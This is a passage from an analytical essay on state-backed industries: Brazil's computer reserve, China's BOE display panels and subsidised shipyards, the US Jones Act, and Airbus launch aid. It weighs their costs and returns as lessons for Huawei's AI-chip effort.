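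Washington and Brazilian industry shared some complaints. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will Keep Computer Import Limits--Brazil*, one was that the law severely limited purchases of foreign equipment for modernising factories. The Americans could press for change from outside, but FIESP and the carmakers had influence over Brazilian politicians.

### The end of the reserve and what it left behind

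The law was already due to expire in October 1992. In July 1986 Brazilian negotiators told the Americans that they had "no present intention" of extending the trade restrictions beyond that year, according to a US government paper in the CIA's archive. Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, had promised in his campaign to dismantle the reserve. Assumpcao recalls in *Brazil's "Reserved Market" Policy* that Collor began at once and that the reserve was effectively dead some time before its official deadline.

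Buyers put off purchases to wait for imports, and several local firms declined steeply. The survivors cut their prices. Quality-adjusted prices in dollars fell by about 15% a quarter after 1990, more than three times as fast as before, but a devaluation exaggerates the change. In Brazilian currency, adjusted for inflation, the rate of decline rose only from 6.6% to 9.4% a quarter. Prices still fell faster once firms expected competition, which suggests that protected firms had been charging more than they needed to.

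The reserve's defenders could point to real achievements. Brazilian firms made almost half of the country's computer sales by 1984, and Langer's *Generations of Scientists and Engineers* ranked Brazil among the world's major microcomputer makers. Cobra's 500 series, launched in 1980, was the first line designed entirely in Brazil, with 92% locally developed components. The policy also gave Brazil bargaining power. The American firms Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and Data General refused to license minicomputer designs to Brazilian companies in 1977 but agreed to in 1984.

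The minicomputer makers struggled to keep up. They had still not mastered the designs they licensed in 1977 when a more powerful generation arrived, and SEI had to let them license newer designs, which were already one to four years old. The Cobra 500 owed much to work begun before the reserve, notably a 1972 project that employed about 200 engineers and drew on two universities. A programme of public research and training might have produced some of the same skills at a lower cost to computer users.

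Bank automation was the reserve's clearest success. Brazil's two largest private banks, Bradesco and Itaú, invested in the computer makers SID and Itautec, and banks also bought these companies' machines. Of the five original minicomputer firms, only SID, which relied on bank business, avoided continued losses up to 1984. A bank that part-owned its supplier shared in the supplier's profits and had a strong incentive to make sure the machines worked. Carmakers and other industrial buyers paid the high prices without a share of the profits.

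Many Brazilian engineers lost their jobs after the market opened, and those who stayed eventually left computer design to become sales representatives for joint ventures with multinational companies.

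## China's display panels: losses that ended in leadership

China spent years supporting its makers of liquid crystal displays (LCDs), the flat screens in most televisions, and they ended up leading the world. Brazil and East Germany also supported industries for years, but theirs never caught up. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that strongly criticises Chinese subsidies, estimates in *How Innovative Is China in the Display Industry?* (2024) that Chinese firms made none of the world's LCD panels in 2004 and 72% in 2024. Caixin Global's *Chinese Panel Makers Report Solid Earnings in 2025 as Market Recovers* (2026) puts the share at 76% in 2025. BOE of Beijing, the largest of these firms, lost money repeatedly as it grew and is the strongest case for long-term state support.

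### A purchase in Korea and a rescue in Beijing

An LCD panel is two sheets of glass with liquid crystal between them. One sheet carries millions of transistors, which factories make by laying down thin films and cutting patterns into them, much as chipmakers do. The industry ranks its plants by generation, and higher generations handle larger sheets of glass. A larger sheet yields more screens from each step.

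BOE entered the business in 2003 by buying the LCD operations of the Korean group Hyundai. By 2005 it was about three years behind the leader, LG, according to *Chapter 4 Government's Role in Industrialization*, missruima's notes on a book by the economist Lan Xiaohuan. BOE had planned to pay for its first big production line by listing it on the stock market. The listing failed after production had started, so the Beijing city government and a state bank arranged $740 million in loans, and the city lent another 2.8 billion yuan that it later converted into shares.

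The line lost heavily in 2005 and 2006. The banks agreed to defer repayment, although the smallest of them held out for a long time. In October 2006 BOE sold 676 million new shares to four buyers. BOE's *2006 年非公开发行 A 股股份解除限售提示性公告* (2009) lists them as its parent companies and two Beijing investment bodies.

After this scare, BOE raised most of its new money by selling shares. A loan can fall due in the middle of a slump, when every panel maker is losing money, but money raised from shares does not have to be repaid. Selling shares therefore gave BOE time to learn. It also removed the lenders who might have forced BOE to stop, which is the danger in what Kornai called a soft budget constraint.

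### How a city paid for a factory

In 2008, Hefei, the capital of the inland province of Anhui, assembled televisions but imported the screens. Panels made up about 70% of the local TV makers' costs, and the makers had no bargaining power over foreign suppliers, according to *A case study of Hefei's government guidance fund* (Shi, 2023). Regulators in China, the EU and the United States later fined Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese panel makers for fixing prices, which partly supports that account. Hefei also had local demand for panels. Three brands with plants planned or running in the city were buying 50 to 70 billion yuan of panels a year, a city official claimed in Marbridge Consulting's *BOE Starts Building 6G LCD Production Line in Hefei* (2009).

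Hefei agreed to help BOE build a 17.5 billion yuan sixth-generation plant. KrASIA's *Hefei's risky investment strategy paid off handsomely* divides this sum into 9 billion of equity and 8.5 billion of bank loans. The city pledged 6 billion yuan when its whole budget was 30.1 billion. It also dropped plans for its first subway line, according to a press account in Pekingnology's *Local Govt as Venture Capital*.

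BOE started building in April 2009, after a glut had cut panel prices by up to 30%. It had made an annual profit only once in four years, yet in June it raised 12 billion yuan by selling new shares (Wang, 2009, *BOE completes 12b yuan share placement*). Hefei's two investment companies bought 3 billion yuan of the shares, about half of what the city had pledged, and eight other investors bought the rest.

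The price explains much of their enthusiasm. The new shares cost 2.40 yuan each in a week when BOE's existing shares closed at 5.87. The discount came at the expense of ordinary shareholders, whose stakes shrank. Someone who bought one share on the market that week would have held 1.2 after BOE gave shareholders one extra share for every five in 2011. At the highest price BOE paid in its late-2025 buybacks, those 1.2 shares would have been worth 5.11 yuan, a loss over sixteen years before counting dividends.

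Hefei kept buying BOE shares. In November 2010 it set up a company, Hefei Rongke, with 10 million yuan of capital, and by mid-December the company was taking part in another BOE share issue. The company said its only motive was investment returns (Hefei Rongke, 2010). By 2011 the city owned 18% of BOE.

### Who carried the losses

BOE's published profits understate how long it lost money:

| Year | Net profit or loss (million yuan) | What lay behind it |
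|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −808 | Flat sales in the financial crisis |
| 2009 | 50 | Helped by a 260 million yuan research subsidy in Hefei |
| 2010 | −2,004 | Start-up of the Hefei plant and refitting of an older line |
| 2011 | 561 | Sale of an energy company |
| 2023 | 2,547 | A loss of 633 without one-off items |
| 2025 | 5,857 | A profit of 4,230 without one-off items |

Marbridge Consulting (2009) noted that BOE could count the 2009 subsidy as profit. The subsidy was five times as large as the profit BOE reported. In November 2011 BOE forecast a loss of at least 3 billion yuan for the year. It then sold its stake in an energy company in Ordos, Inner Mongolia, and its *2011 年度业绩预告修正公告* (2012) revised the forecast to a profit.

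For bigger plants, cities took over most of the risk. In 2015 BOE and Hefei set up a company to build the world's first generation 10.5 plant, which makes panels for very large televisions. Shareholders put in 24 billion yuan, with 2 billion from BOE and the rest from city-led funds, according to BOE's July 2022 filing. BOE's share amounted to about 5% of the plant's assets at the end of 2020, but BOE ran the plant because the funds had agreed to vote with it. Wuhan accepted similar terms in 2017. Caixin Global's *BOE Technology to Build $7 Billion LCD Plant in Wuhan* (2017) reported that the local side would initially put in up to 20 billion yuan and BOE 6 billion.

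The state is supposed to sell its stake once a plant runs smoothly. In late 2022 BOE bought one Hefei district's 28% stake in the 10.5-generation plant for 6.9 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's BOE to Spend Almost USD1 Billion to Hike Stake in Hefei*. The district had paid 6.8 billion, so it earned almost nothing, though it did well to get its money back from a plant that had just lost 2.7 billion yuan in nine months. If the money was tied up for five years and could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, the district gave up about 1.4 billion yuan, a fifth of its investment. If a private investor would have demanded 10%, the subsidy was 4 billion, or 60%.

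ITIF counts $3.9 billion of government subsidies to BOE from 2010 to 2021. It also estimates that the state covers 50% to 70% of the investment cost of Chinese display plants, and that local support can reach 85%. Display Daily puts the maximum at 75%. These percentages include share purchases and loans, and the Hefei sale shows that cities can recover some of that money. The $3.9 billion therefore leaves out most of the state's help, but counting all of that help as a gift would overstate the subsidy.

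### Building when rivals could not

Panel prices rise and fall sharply because a new plant takes years to build and then adds a lot of output at once. Depreciation makes up 30% to 40% of the cost of an LCD panel. Suppose a panel costs $100 to make, including $35 of depreciation, and the price drops to $80. A firm with a working plant will keep it running, because each panel still brings in $15 more than the $65 spent on materials, labour and power. But no firm that has to repay its investors would build another plant at that panel price.

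BOE could build plants even in a downturn, with money from cities that weren't pressing for a return. When demand recovered, it had a new plant with larger glass and lower costs, while its rivals had older ones. BOE's extra output also held prices down in the good years, when rivals would normally have earned the money for their next plant. After a few of these cycles, it made sense for Korean and Japanese firms to stop investing in LCDs.

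ITIF reports that Japanese firms stopped investing in the largest LCD plants around 2010, and that Sharp announced the closure of its tenth-generation plant in 2024. Korean firms' share of the LCD market fell from 36% to 4% over two decades. They also had a better market to move to, since Samsung and LG were leading in OLED, a newer kind of screen whose pixels emit their own light. Taiwanese firms had weaker alternatives and still hold 22% of the LCD market, down from 38%.

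With most competitors gone, Chinese firms can now steady prices by cutting production, as they did in 2025, according to Caixin Global. Yet dominance has not made BOE very profitable, and its return on equity for 2025 was 4.4% (BOE, 2026). TCL's panel business, part of a private group that used much the same kind of city finance, earned 5.4 billion yuan on about half of BOE's revenue.

By Mill's standard BOE has probably succeeded, because after about twenty years it makes a profit even without one-off items, which under Chinese accounting rules include many government grants. Bastable's standard is harder to meet, since a 4.4% return is less than most investors would want from such a risky business. The case for BOE then depends on benefits outside the company: cheaper screens for Chinese TV makers, and a display cluster in Hefei whose annual output Shi puts at more than 100 billion yuan.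 Nobody knows how much Hefei would have grown if it had built a subway instead.

BOE is famous partly because it succeeded. KrASIA lists three electric-car firms and four chip ventures outside Hefei that took local government money and went bankrupt, in some cases after fraud. *Lan Xiaohuan on China's Local Government Competition and Overcapacity* describes how the city of Xinyu kept rescuing LDK, a solar company, until its debts reached 51.6 billion yuan against assets of 13.7 billion. For several years, BOE and LDK would have looked much alike to the officials funding them.

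### Samsung's losses in memory chips

Samsung had gone through something similar in the 1980s, with a private conglomerate rather than a state covering the losses. Its founder, Lee Byung-chul, announced in March 1983 that it would make memory chips, according to the *SEAJ Journal* (2014), a Japanese trade magazine. Samsung had its first 64-kilobit chips by December, about four years after the leaders. Then the market collapsed, and by 1985 the price of a chip had fallen from $3.50 to 35 cents. *FAB / VOL. II*, an unsigned online history and so a weak source, puts the accumulated losses at more than $300 million by the end of 1986, which exceeded the chip unit's entire equity.

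Samsung kept going, and its lag shrank to about two years with the one-megabit chip in 1986. In 1992 it was the first firm to develop a 64-megabit chip, and it went on to take the largest share of the market, according to Asia Business Daily. It also invested early in larger wafers, which lower the cost of each chip. In *How Samsung Got Into the Chip Business*, Martin quotes a Samsung veteran who says the firm could stay above break-even in downturns when its competitors lost money.

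East Germany had a sample one-megabit chip in 1988, only two years after Samsung, but its programme failed. Samsung had licensed its first design from the American firm Micron, could buy the same machines as its competitors, and sold its chips around the world. East Germany had to smuggle its machines and could sell few of its chips outside the Soviet bloc.

### OLED, where the leaders are still moving

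OLED screens are a harder test for BOE than LCDs because Samsung and LG are still improving them. BOE was supplying iPhone screens by 2021, and in 2024 ITIF estimated that Chinese products were at most 18 months behind Korean ones. In the first half of 2026 BOE shipped more phone screens of all kinds than any other company, about 280 million, according to InternetUA's *Samsung вперше втратила лідерство на ринку дисплеїв для смартфонів* (2026). But in flexible OLEDs, the more advanced type, it shipped 81 million to Samsung's 120 million, and Samsung's shipments grew more than twice as fast.

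Korean firms lead Chinese firms by much more in OLED revenue than in shipments. EconoTimes' *South Korea Retakes OLED Shipment Lead as Revenue Share Reaches 68.3%* (2026) reports that Korean firms shipped 50.1% of the world's OLED panels in that half-year and Chinese firms 49.8%, but that Korean firms took 68.3% of the revenue. The average Korean panel therefore sold for a little over twice as much as the average Chinese one, partly because Korean firms make more of the large panels for televisions. The memory shortage may also have helped them. Hwang (2026), in *스마트폰 OLED 출하량 올해 7.3%↓…삼성디스플레이 1위 유지*, cites a forecast that phone makers will buy fewer cheap OLEDs this year and more foldable ones. Still, China's share of revenue fell from 34.5% a year earlier, and Korea's has risen since 2024.

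Chinese firms are responding as they did with LCDs. In June 2026 BOE began mass-producing laptop OLEDs at a 63 billion yuan plant in Chengdu, a month before Samsung started its own plant of the same generation. Kwon (2026), in *中 OLED 공세 거세진다…삼성은 '8.6세대'·LG는 '공정 혁신' 맞불*, cautions that BOE's costs will depend on its yield, which is harder to keep high on bigger panels. BOE is paying a larger share this time. It owns 52.6% of the Chengdu plant, according to Wang (2023), in *Chinese Display Panel Giant BOE Joins Hands With SOEs*, and two city funds own the rest.

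Hefei has meanwhile taken on a weaker firm, Visionox, another OLED maker, which lost $225 million in the first three quarters of 2025 while building a $7.5 billion plant. Hefei's investment arm then put in $412 million to raise its stake to 32%, as OLED-Info's *The goverment of Hefei invests $412 million in Visionox* reports.

The Korean firms do not look ready to leave. LG Display has just made a first-half profit for the first time in five years. *As Samsung, BOE expand 8.6G OLED capacity, can LGD keep its edge* (Chiang, 2026) attributes this to the move from LCD to OLED.

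### What BOE had that Huawei lacks

BOE could buy almost everything it needed. Foreign firms sold panel-making machines to Chinese plants, and the American glassmaker Corning joined the cluster in Hefei, so state money could build a modern factory within two or three years. By contrast, SMIC cannot buy EUV machines at any price, and Huawei cannot legally buy the best memory. ITIF notes that nearly 70% of the display manufacturing process resembles chipmaking, so some skills will carry over. But panel makers align their patterns to within a few thousand nanometres, while SMIC's finest lines are 32 nanometres apart.

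LCD technology was also no longer changing very quickly. A television buyer wants a large, cheap screen and will hardly notice if the factory is three years behind, but an AI company with slower chips uses more electricity and time every day. Still, companies can catch up while a technology is changing quickly. Samsung did so in memory while chips were quadrupling in capacity every few years, and BOE has stayed fairly close in OLED. Both could buy the tools their rivals used, which suggests that access to tools matters more than whether the technology is mature.

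Huawei meets the demand condition most easily, since it can sell every chip it makes. Exports are more doubtful. BOE's panels leave China inside televisions, laptops and phones, so buyers around the world pay for its learning. Huawei switched on its first foreign cluster of Ascend 950s only in November 2026, and every chip it exports is one fewer for a Chinese lab.

BOE's success also depended on its rivals giving up. Other LCD makers were earning little or nothing, so a subsidised competitor could push them to invest elsewhere. But Nvidia and TSMC are very profitable and cannot keep up with their orders. Chinese price competition is unlikely to make them build less, particularly while Huawei's output is about 4% of Nvidia's.

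Other parts of China's chip industry look more like BOE. SMIC's older factories use machines that it could mostly buy abroad, their technology changes slowly, and China can export their chips inside cars and appliances. Long-term state funding has a much better chance of producing a world leader there than in AI processors.

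## Shipbuilding in China and the United States

China also used heavy state support to become the world's largest builder of merchant ships, which rely on much older technology than display panels. The United States has protected its shipyards since 1920, and they now build at most five large merchant ships a year. Both governments want yards that could support their navies in a war. China subsidised yards that sell to the whole world, while the United States reserved a small home market for its yards, whose customers pay for the protection through higher prices.

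### China's 2006 plan

In 2002 the Chinese premier, Zhu Rongji, told a state shipbuilding group that China hoped to become the largest shipbuilding country by 2015. The Five-Year Plan for 2006–2010 named shipbuilding a strategic industry. A separate plan set targets of 15 million deadweight tons (the weight ships can carry) a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015. Chinese yards met both targets years early.

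*Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) divides China's support for shipbuilding into three kinds. Production support lowered the cost of each ship through cheap steel, export credit and loans to ship buyers. Investment support was cheap long-term loans and faster tax write-offs for equipment. Entry support, mainly cheap coastal land and quick licences, made it easier to open a yard. Between 2006 and 2008, more than 30 new yards opened in China each year, while Japan and South Korea each averaged about one.

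Ship prices collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 the Chinese government stopped accepting applications for new yards, and from 2014 it steered subsidies and bank loans towards a "White List" of sixty firms.

### Estimating subsidies that nobody published

No government office published the amounts, so Barwick and colleagues worked backwards from what the yards did. A yard gains from another order as long as the price exceeds the cost of building the ship. Each extra order costs more than the last, because docks and workers get busier, so the yard stops when that cost has risen to about the price. In simplified form:

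price ≈ base cost + b × orders + effects of steel prices, equipment and existing work − subsidy

For bulk carriers, which carry loose cargo such as grain and ore, b is about 7,290 yuan per ton for every 100,000 tons ordered in a quarter. Tons here are compensated tons, which count a complicated ship as more than a simple one of the same size. If a yard takes 29,000 tons more orders in a quarter than it would have taken before 2006, at the same ship price, steel price and capacity, the extra orders raise its costs by about 2,100 yuan a ton. They make sense only if something else has lowered its costs by that much.

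Barwick and colleagues applied this reasoning to quarterly orders at 420 Chinese, Japanese and South Korean yards from 1998 to 2014. They estimate that production support was worth 2,100 yuan a ton in 2006–2008, or 14–18% of the average price, and 1,220 yuan from 2009. With this method, anything else that cut Chinese costs after 2006 would look like a subsidy. They got similar results when they compared Chinese yards directly with Japanese and Korean ones, and when they left out new yards, which might have had better equipment.

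Chinese yards also kept buying equipment after ship prices fell. The three economists infer from this that the state covered 27% of the cost of investment in 2006–2008 and 46% afterwards. They also compared the number of new yards with the profits a new yard could expect, and concluded that support covered 51% to 64% of the cost of opening one, depending on the province.

The total comes to 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) from 2006 to 2013. An earlier version of the study, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019), in *China’s Industrial Policy*, had a lower total but larger effects on investment and entry:

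| | 2019 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Entry support (billion yuan) | 330 | 431 |
| Production support (billion yuan) | 159 | 156 |
| Investment support (billion yuan) | 51 | 37 |
| Total (billion yuan) | 550 | 624 |
| Increase in Chinese yards' investment | 270% | 140% |
| Increase in new yards | 200% | 120% |
| Increase in China's world market share | 40% | 42% |

(The three amounts in the 2019 version add up to 540 billion, slightly less than its stated total.) The estimate of production support, which draws on thousands of observations of yards' orders, hardly changed. The estimate of entry support rose by 30%. It depends on the value of a new yard, which comes from a model of the yard's future profits, so the largest part of the total is also the least certain. ITIF (2026) puts China's "direct subsidies" to shipbuilding since the early 2000s at over $90 billion. If that figure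 comes from this study, "direct" is misleading, since more than two-thirds of the sum is the estimated value of cheaper land and easier licensing.

About 90% of the support came in 2006–2008. On these figures, it cost somewhat under 1% of China's GDP in each of those years. The extra cost of Huawei's best chips today is roughly a tenth of that share of GDP.

### A poor return

The support raised China's share of the world market from 29% to 42% between 2006 and 2013, according to Barwick and colleagues. South Korea's share fell from 48% to 39% and Japan's from 23% to 20%. Only 30% of the additional Chinese output added to the world's supply, while the rest replaced ships that Korean and Japanese yards would have built.

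For every 100 yuan of support, Chinese yards gained only 18 yuan of profit over their lifetimes. Those profits include the subsidy, so a yard that kept the money and changed nothing else would have gained 100 yuan. The calculation runs to 2050 and assumes that production and investment support continue until then, which brings total support to 770 billion yuan and additional profit to 135 billion.

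Much of the rest went into yards that China didn't need. Without the subsidies, Chinese yards would have built 19% more per unit of equipment in the slump of 2009–2013. New yards were idle more often than those that existed before 2005, and the number of active yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020. Another large part went to ship buyers. The subsidies lowered the price of bulk carriers by about 10% in 2006–2008 and by 17% after that, and the world's shipowners gained 290 billion yuan. Few of them were Chinese, so counting the gains of Chinese shipowners raises the return only from 18% to 24%.

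Cheaper ships also lowered the cost of shipping goods, which matters to China as the world's largest exporter. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the subsidies cost an average of $11.3 billion a year and raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year. Additional trade does not raise income by the same amount, but the subsidies would pay for themselves on this benefit alone if China gained about 8 cents from each additional dollar of trade. The study does not establish how much China gained.

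The infant-industry argument doesn't strengthen the case for shipbuilding subsidies, because the three economists found no sign that costs fell as yards built more ships. Bulk carriers and tankers are decades-old designs, so yards have little left to learn about building them. Chipmakers' costs do fall steeply with output, so support for chips could earn a better return than support for ships.

### When to give support, and to whom

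Barwick and colleagues used their model to test other ways of spending the money:

| Policy | Additional lifetime profit per 100 yuan of support |
|---|---|
| China's actual mix | 18 |
| Entry support only | 32 |
| Production support only | 50 |
| Investment support only | 74 |
| Production and investment support in the 2006–2008 boom | 38 |
| The same amount in the 2009–2013 slump | 70 |
| Production and investment support after 2013, all yards | 37 |
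| The same support, 56 most profitable yards only | 71 |
| Support with a fixed end in 2013, all yards | 55 |
| Support with a fixed end in 2013, 50 most profitable yards only | 75 |

Support for entry worked poorly because it attracted small, high-cost yards that would not otherwise have opened. Less efficient yards received about half of the entry support, while the more efficient half of the industry received 82% of the production support.

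Subsidies achieved more in a slump than in a boom. In a boom, the docks are full, so building one more ship means paying for overtime or rushing to build a new dock. In a slump, docks and workers are already available. The weakest yards also get few orders in a slump, so less of the money reaches them. China spent most of its money during the boom. The display maker BOE, by contrast, used money from city governments to build plants when panel prices were low.

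China's chipmakers are now in a boom. SMIC's factories are almost full, so new money for them probably buys less than it would in a slump. But a government that wants more AI chips soon can't wait for a slump.

The results of supporting selected yards depend on choosing the right ones, which officials found hard. Barwick and colleagues could match 56 White List firms to their data, and only 31 of these were among the 56 firms their model ranked most profitable. State-owned firms made up 65% of the official list but 55% of the model's. Even so, Barwick and colleagues think the return improved as support shifted from new yards to established ones.

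The gain from a fixed end date also depends on shipyards believing it. In the model, every firm knows when the subsidies will stop and acts accordingly, and the best subsidy period is three to five years. Kornai's work on soft budgets gives good reason to doubt that a real government could convince its largest employers that support will end on schedule. China's support had no end date and continues in some form today.

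None of these alternatives reaches 100. On profit alone, the best policy in the table still loses a quarter of the money.

### Chinese yards in 2026

Chinese yards completed 58 million deadweight tons in the first nine months of 2026, or 63.6% of the world total, according to industry association figures in CNFOL's *船舶行业* (2026). They also won 81.8% of new orders, according to ministry data in Global Times' *Shipbuilding industry is defined by both competition and cooperation* (2026). China's share varies with the measure, and for the first half of the year one ministry put its share of output at 62.2% and another at 55.4%, according to Global Times' *China’s shipbuilding industry sees stellar growth in first 6 months* (2026) and Xinhua's *中 조선업, 상반기 3대 지표 세계 1위 수성...글로벌 시장 과반 이상 점유* (2026).

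MarineLink's *Global Shipyard Orderbook Up 13%, China Dominates* (2026) reports estimates from the shipping association BIMCO that on 1 September Chinese yards held 64% of the world's orders in compensated tons, against 19% for South Korea and 6% for Japan. The Chinese yards had enough work for 4.2 years. More than 90% of their output goes to foreign shipowners, according to Xinhua.

The yards are also making money. Xinhua reports that the state builder CSSC expected a first-half profit of 9.2 to 11 billion yuan, at least three times as much as a year earlier. Barwick and colleagues' data end in early 2014, so their model may have missed some of this boom. Including all of it would not change their verdict much, because they discount future money by 2% a quarter, so a profit of 10 billion yuan in 2026 counts for about as much as 2 billion in 2006. Lifting the return from 18% to 28% would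 take about 375 billion yuan of additional profit if it all came in 2026. The industry has met Mill's condition that it can pay its way, but it probably fails Bastable's, unless the trade or military benefits were large.

The military case rests on shipyards that build both naval and merchant vessels. Thirteen subsidiaries of China's two big state groups built naval vessels in the period Barwick and colleagues studied, typically alongside merchant ships, and their output of both rose severalfold between 2006 and 2013. Barwick and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because data on warships are scarce and the navy might have expanded anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Commercial Shipbuilding in a Global Context* (2023), a briefing for US lawmakers, the Pentagon wrote in 2021 that China's naval buildup could "piggyback" on commercial shipbuilding. EconoTimes'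 *China's Shipbuilding Lead Could Provide Capacity for Naval Growth* (2026) reported in November that a US commission thinks some of the commercial yards' capacity could go to military production.

The American military already uses Chinese-built ships. The Congressional Research Service notes that three of the ten commercial tankers chosen to carry fuel for the Pentagon were built in Chinese yards. So were seven of the twelve newest ships in a similar fleet for dry cargo.

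### A century of the Jones Act

Senator Wesley Jones of Washington State sponsored the Merchant Marine Act of 1920, and its protections for domestic shipping are known as the Jones Act. Ships that carry cargo between American ports must be American-built, American-owned and American-crewed, and must fly the US flag. Yards may import parts such as engines but must assemble the ships in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Shipbuilding to Improve Domestic Supply Chains* (2025), the aim was a merchant fleet that could carry most of the country's trade and help the navy in war.

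The Act never covered foreign trade, for which the government paid a separate construction subsidy. The subsidy was supposed to let American owners buy American-built ships at the world price. According to the US International Trade Commission (USITC), officials estimated the cost difference between American and foreign yards and paid up to 50% of the ship's price. This gave yards little reason to become more efficient, since a yard that narrowed the gap would have received a smaller subsidy.

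Thirty years of subsidy kept American yards open without making them competitive. They delivered an average of 18 ships a year from 1951 to 1981, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes the Jones Act. In most years that was no more than 3% of the world's deliveries. In 1973–74 the yards held orders for nearly 100 commercial ships, according to a MarineLink history of the industry. The Reagan administration stopped funding the subsidy in 1981. By 1989 orders for large ocean-going ships had fallen to zero, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OECD Shipbuilding Agreement and Legislation in the 105th Congress*.

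The Jones Act remained, and it probably supports all remaining commercial shipbuilding in the United States. American yards built none of the American-flagged ships that trade abroad. At the end of 2022 China had 1,794 large ships under construction and the United States had five.

### Too small to catch up

American merchant ships cost four to five times as much as Asian ones, according to EconoFact, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) similarly estimates "four or more times". *Repeal the Jones Act* (2026), an Americans for Prosperity campaign paper that cites CRS, puts the extra cost of a medium-sized tanker at $190 million. If the ratio is right, such a tanker costs about $50 to $60 million abroad and $240 to $250 million in the United States.

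The high price keeps orders low, which in turn keeps the price high. Foreign owners have bought no large American-built ship in decades, so the yards depend on domestic routes. Most of these routes either serve Hawaii, Alaska and Puerto Rico, which have no domestic land route to the rest of the country, or are used to carry fuel along the Gulf Coast to Florida. The fleet that qualifies under the Act shrank from 181 ships in 2000 to 93 in 2025. If each ship lasts 20 years, the nominal life of a tanker, the whole market is four to five ships a year, too few for any yard to build up much practice.

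Owners also extend the lives of their ships. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that one company is spending over $60 million on new engines for tankers built in 2006 or earlier. Another ship, built in 1980, was towed from California to China for conversion.

The yards have struggled even with the market to themselves. Six of them built 41 large merchant ships between 2010 and 2023, and the yards in Philadelphia and San Diego built 34 of them. The Philadelphia yard nearly ran out of orders before it won a government contract for five training ships, and it was still losing money in 2023. The San Diego yard depends mainly on navy work.

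At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, a shipbuilders' representative said the Act sustains their yards "at no cost to the federal government". This is true because customers pay instead, as they did under Brazil's computer reserve. If five ships are built a year at an extra $190 million each, the total is just under $1 billion, or about 0.003% of American GDP. Shippers pay more than this because the ships are also expensive to run, and some trade never happens. Puerto Rico imports rice from China, and a fertiliser plant in Louisiana uses phosphate from Peru because shipping it from Florida costs more.

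Brazil's carmakers turned against protection of the computer industry because they needed computers to compete abroad. Few American companies have a strong reason to fight the Jones Act, because most can send goods by truck, rail or pipeline, or buy them from another country, while the yards, shipowners and maritime workers would lose a great deal if it were repealed. An industry this small can survive almost indefinitely on what its customers pay.

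But the yards' small size, which makes them affordable, also makes them a poor wartime reserve. The fleet has no tankers for liquefied natural gas and no ocean-going ships for dry bulk cargo. The Congressional Research Service's *Shipping Under the Jones Act* reports that the Pentagon plans to renew its reserve fleet partly with used foreign ships. Huawei's output of AI chips is also small, and China can easily afford the extra cost. But unlike the owners of American ships, China's AI companies can't get by with a few replacements a year, because their rivals keep adding computing capacity.

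### Trying to revive the American yards

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to restore American "maritime dominance". It called for stronger incentives for domestic shipbuilding and a larger fleet of American-built ships. The main bill to support this, the SHIPS for America Act, had not reached a floor vote in Congress by October 2026, according to *The Markets Impacting the Revival of US Naval & Commercial Shipbuilding* (Kunkel, 2026).

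The government then loosened the Jones Act because of war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the fighting effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied gas. On 17 March the government suspended the Act for hundreds of energy and farm products (Lewis, 2026, *The Jones Act Waiver of 2026*). Officials have reviewed voyages case by case since August. In November the White House extended the waiver for the third time (Murray, 2026, *White House Extends Jones Act Waiver For Third Time*), and it now runs through February 2027.

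Congress passed the Jones Act so that the country would have its own ships in an emergency, yet in this emergency the government turned to foreign ones. Carpenter (2026), who heads a trade association for barge and tugboat companies, defends the Act in *America's Maritime Future is Worth More Than a Penny at the Pump*, arguing that the waiver mostly moved commercial fuel, not military supplies, and saved drivers less than a penny a gallon.

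Americans for Prosperity's *The Jones Act Does Not Put America First* replies that American ships were fully employed throughout, so foreign ships filled a gap. It reports that in the waiver's first 50 days, shipments of diesel products from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast, Hawaii and Alaska were about four times those of the whole previous year. Shipments can increase this much while drivers save only a little at the pump, because coastal shipping is a small part of the price of fuel.

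The effect on shipyards may last longer than the effect on drivers. The consultancy PwC calculated for the Transportation Institute, an industry body, that a long waiver could cut American shipbuilding activity by $2.6 billion, according to The Maritime Executive's *Study*. The industry paid for that estimate, but the reasoning is sound. An owner has little reason to order a $250 million American tanker if a $50 million foreign one may soon compete on the same route.

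## Airliners: Airbus and China's COMAC

Aircraft makers learn a great deal from every plane they build, whereas shipyards have little left to learn about building a bulk carrier. Engineers first measured the learning curve in American aircraft factories in the 1930s. Airliners resemble AI chips in other ways: a new model costs billions of dollars to develop, only a few firms can make one, and each generation does the same work with less energy. Europe's Airbus entered the market in 1970 with government money and overtook Boeing about three decades later. COMAC, a Chinese state company, entered in 2008 and had delivered 45 of its main airliner, the C919, by early December 2026.

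### Loans that depended on sales

Before Airbus, Europe's manufacturers together built 13% of large passenger aircraft, half as many as the American firm Douglas, according to *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing* by American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours industrial policy. No private investor was willing to finance a European rival to Boeing. In 1967 the French, British and German governments agreed to pay the whole cost of developing a shared wide-body jet, the future A300, according to *How Airbus took off* in the magazine Works in Progress. The partnership became formal in 1970, and Spain and the Netherlands soon joined.

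The partners divided the work among their own industries. France made the cockpit, Britain the wings, Germany parts of the fuselage, the Netherlands the flaps and Spain the horizontal tail.

Governments supported later models mainly through launch aid. They lent Airbus part of the cost of developing a plane, and Airbus repaid the loan with a royalty on each one it sold. If the plane sold badly, Airbus repaid less, so the state took much of the risk that shareholders would normally take. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which argued the American case against these loans, described them as unsecured, with little or no interest and most of the repayment due late.

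A 1992 agreement with Washington limited launch aid to a third of a plane's development cost and required governments to charge at least the interest rate they paid to borrow. The largest example of this aid was for the double-decker A380. *WTO Dispute Settlement Proceedings*, an article in *Intereconomics*, puts the plane's development cost at €11.9 billion, more than the stock-market value of Airbus's parent company at the time. Governments lent €3.5 billion of this. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021 after about 250 deliveries, far fewer than it had forecast, so the governments collected far less in royalties.

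Other loans did better. Airbus's German arm had repaid all its earlier launch aid by 1999. When the *Intereconomics* article appeared, Britain had recovered about 65% of the €2.2 billion it had lent since 1982.

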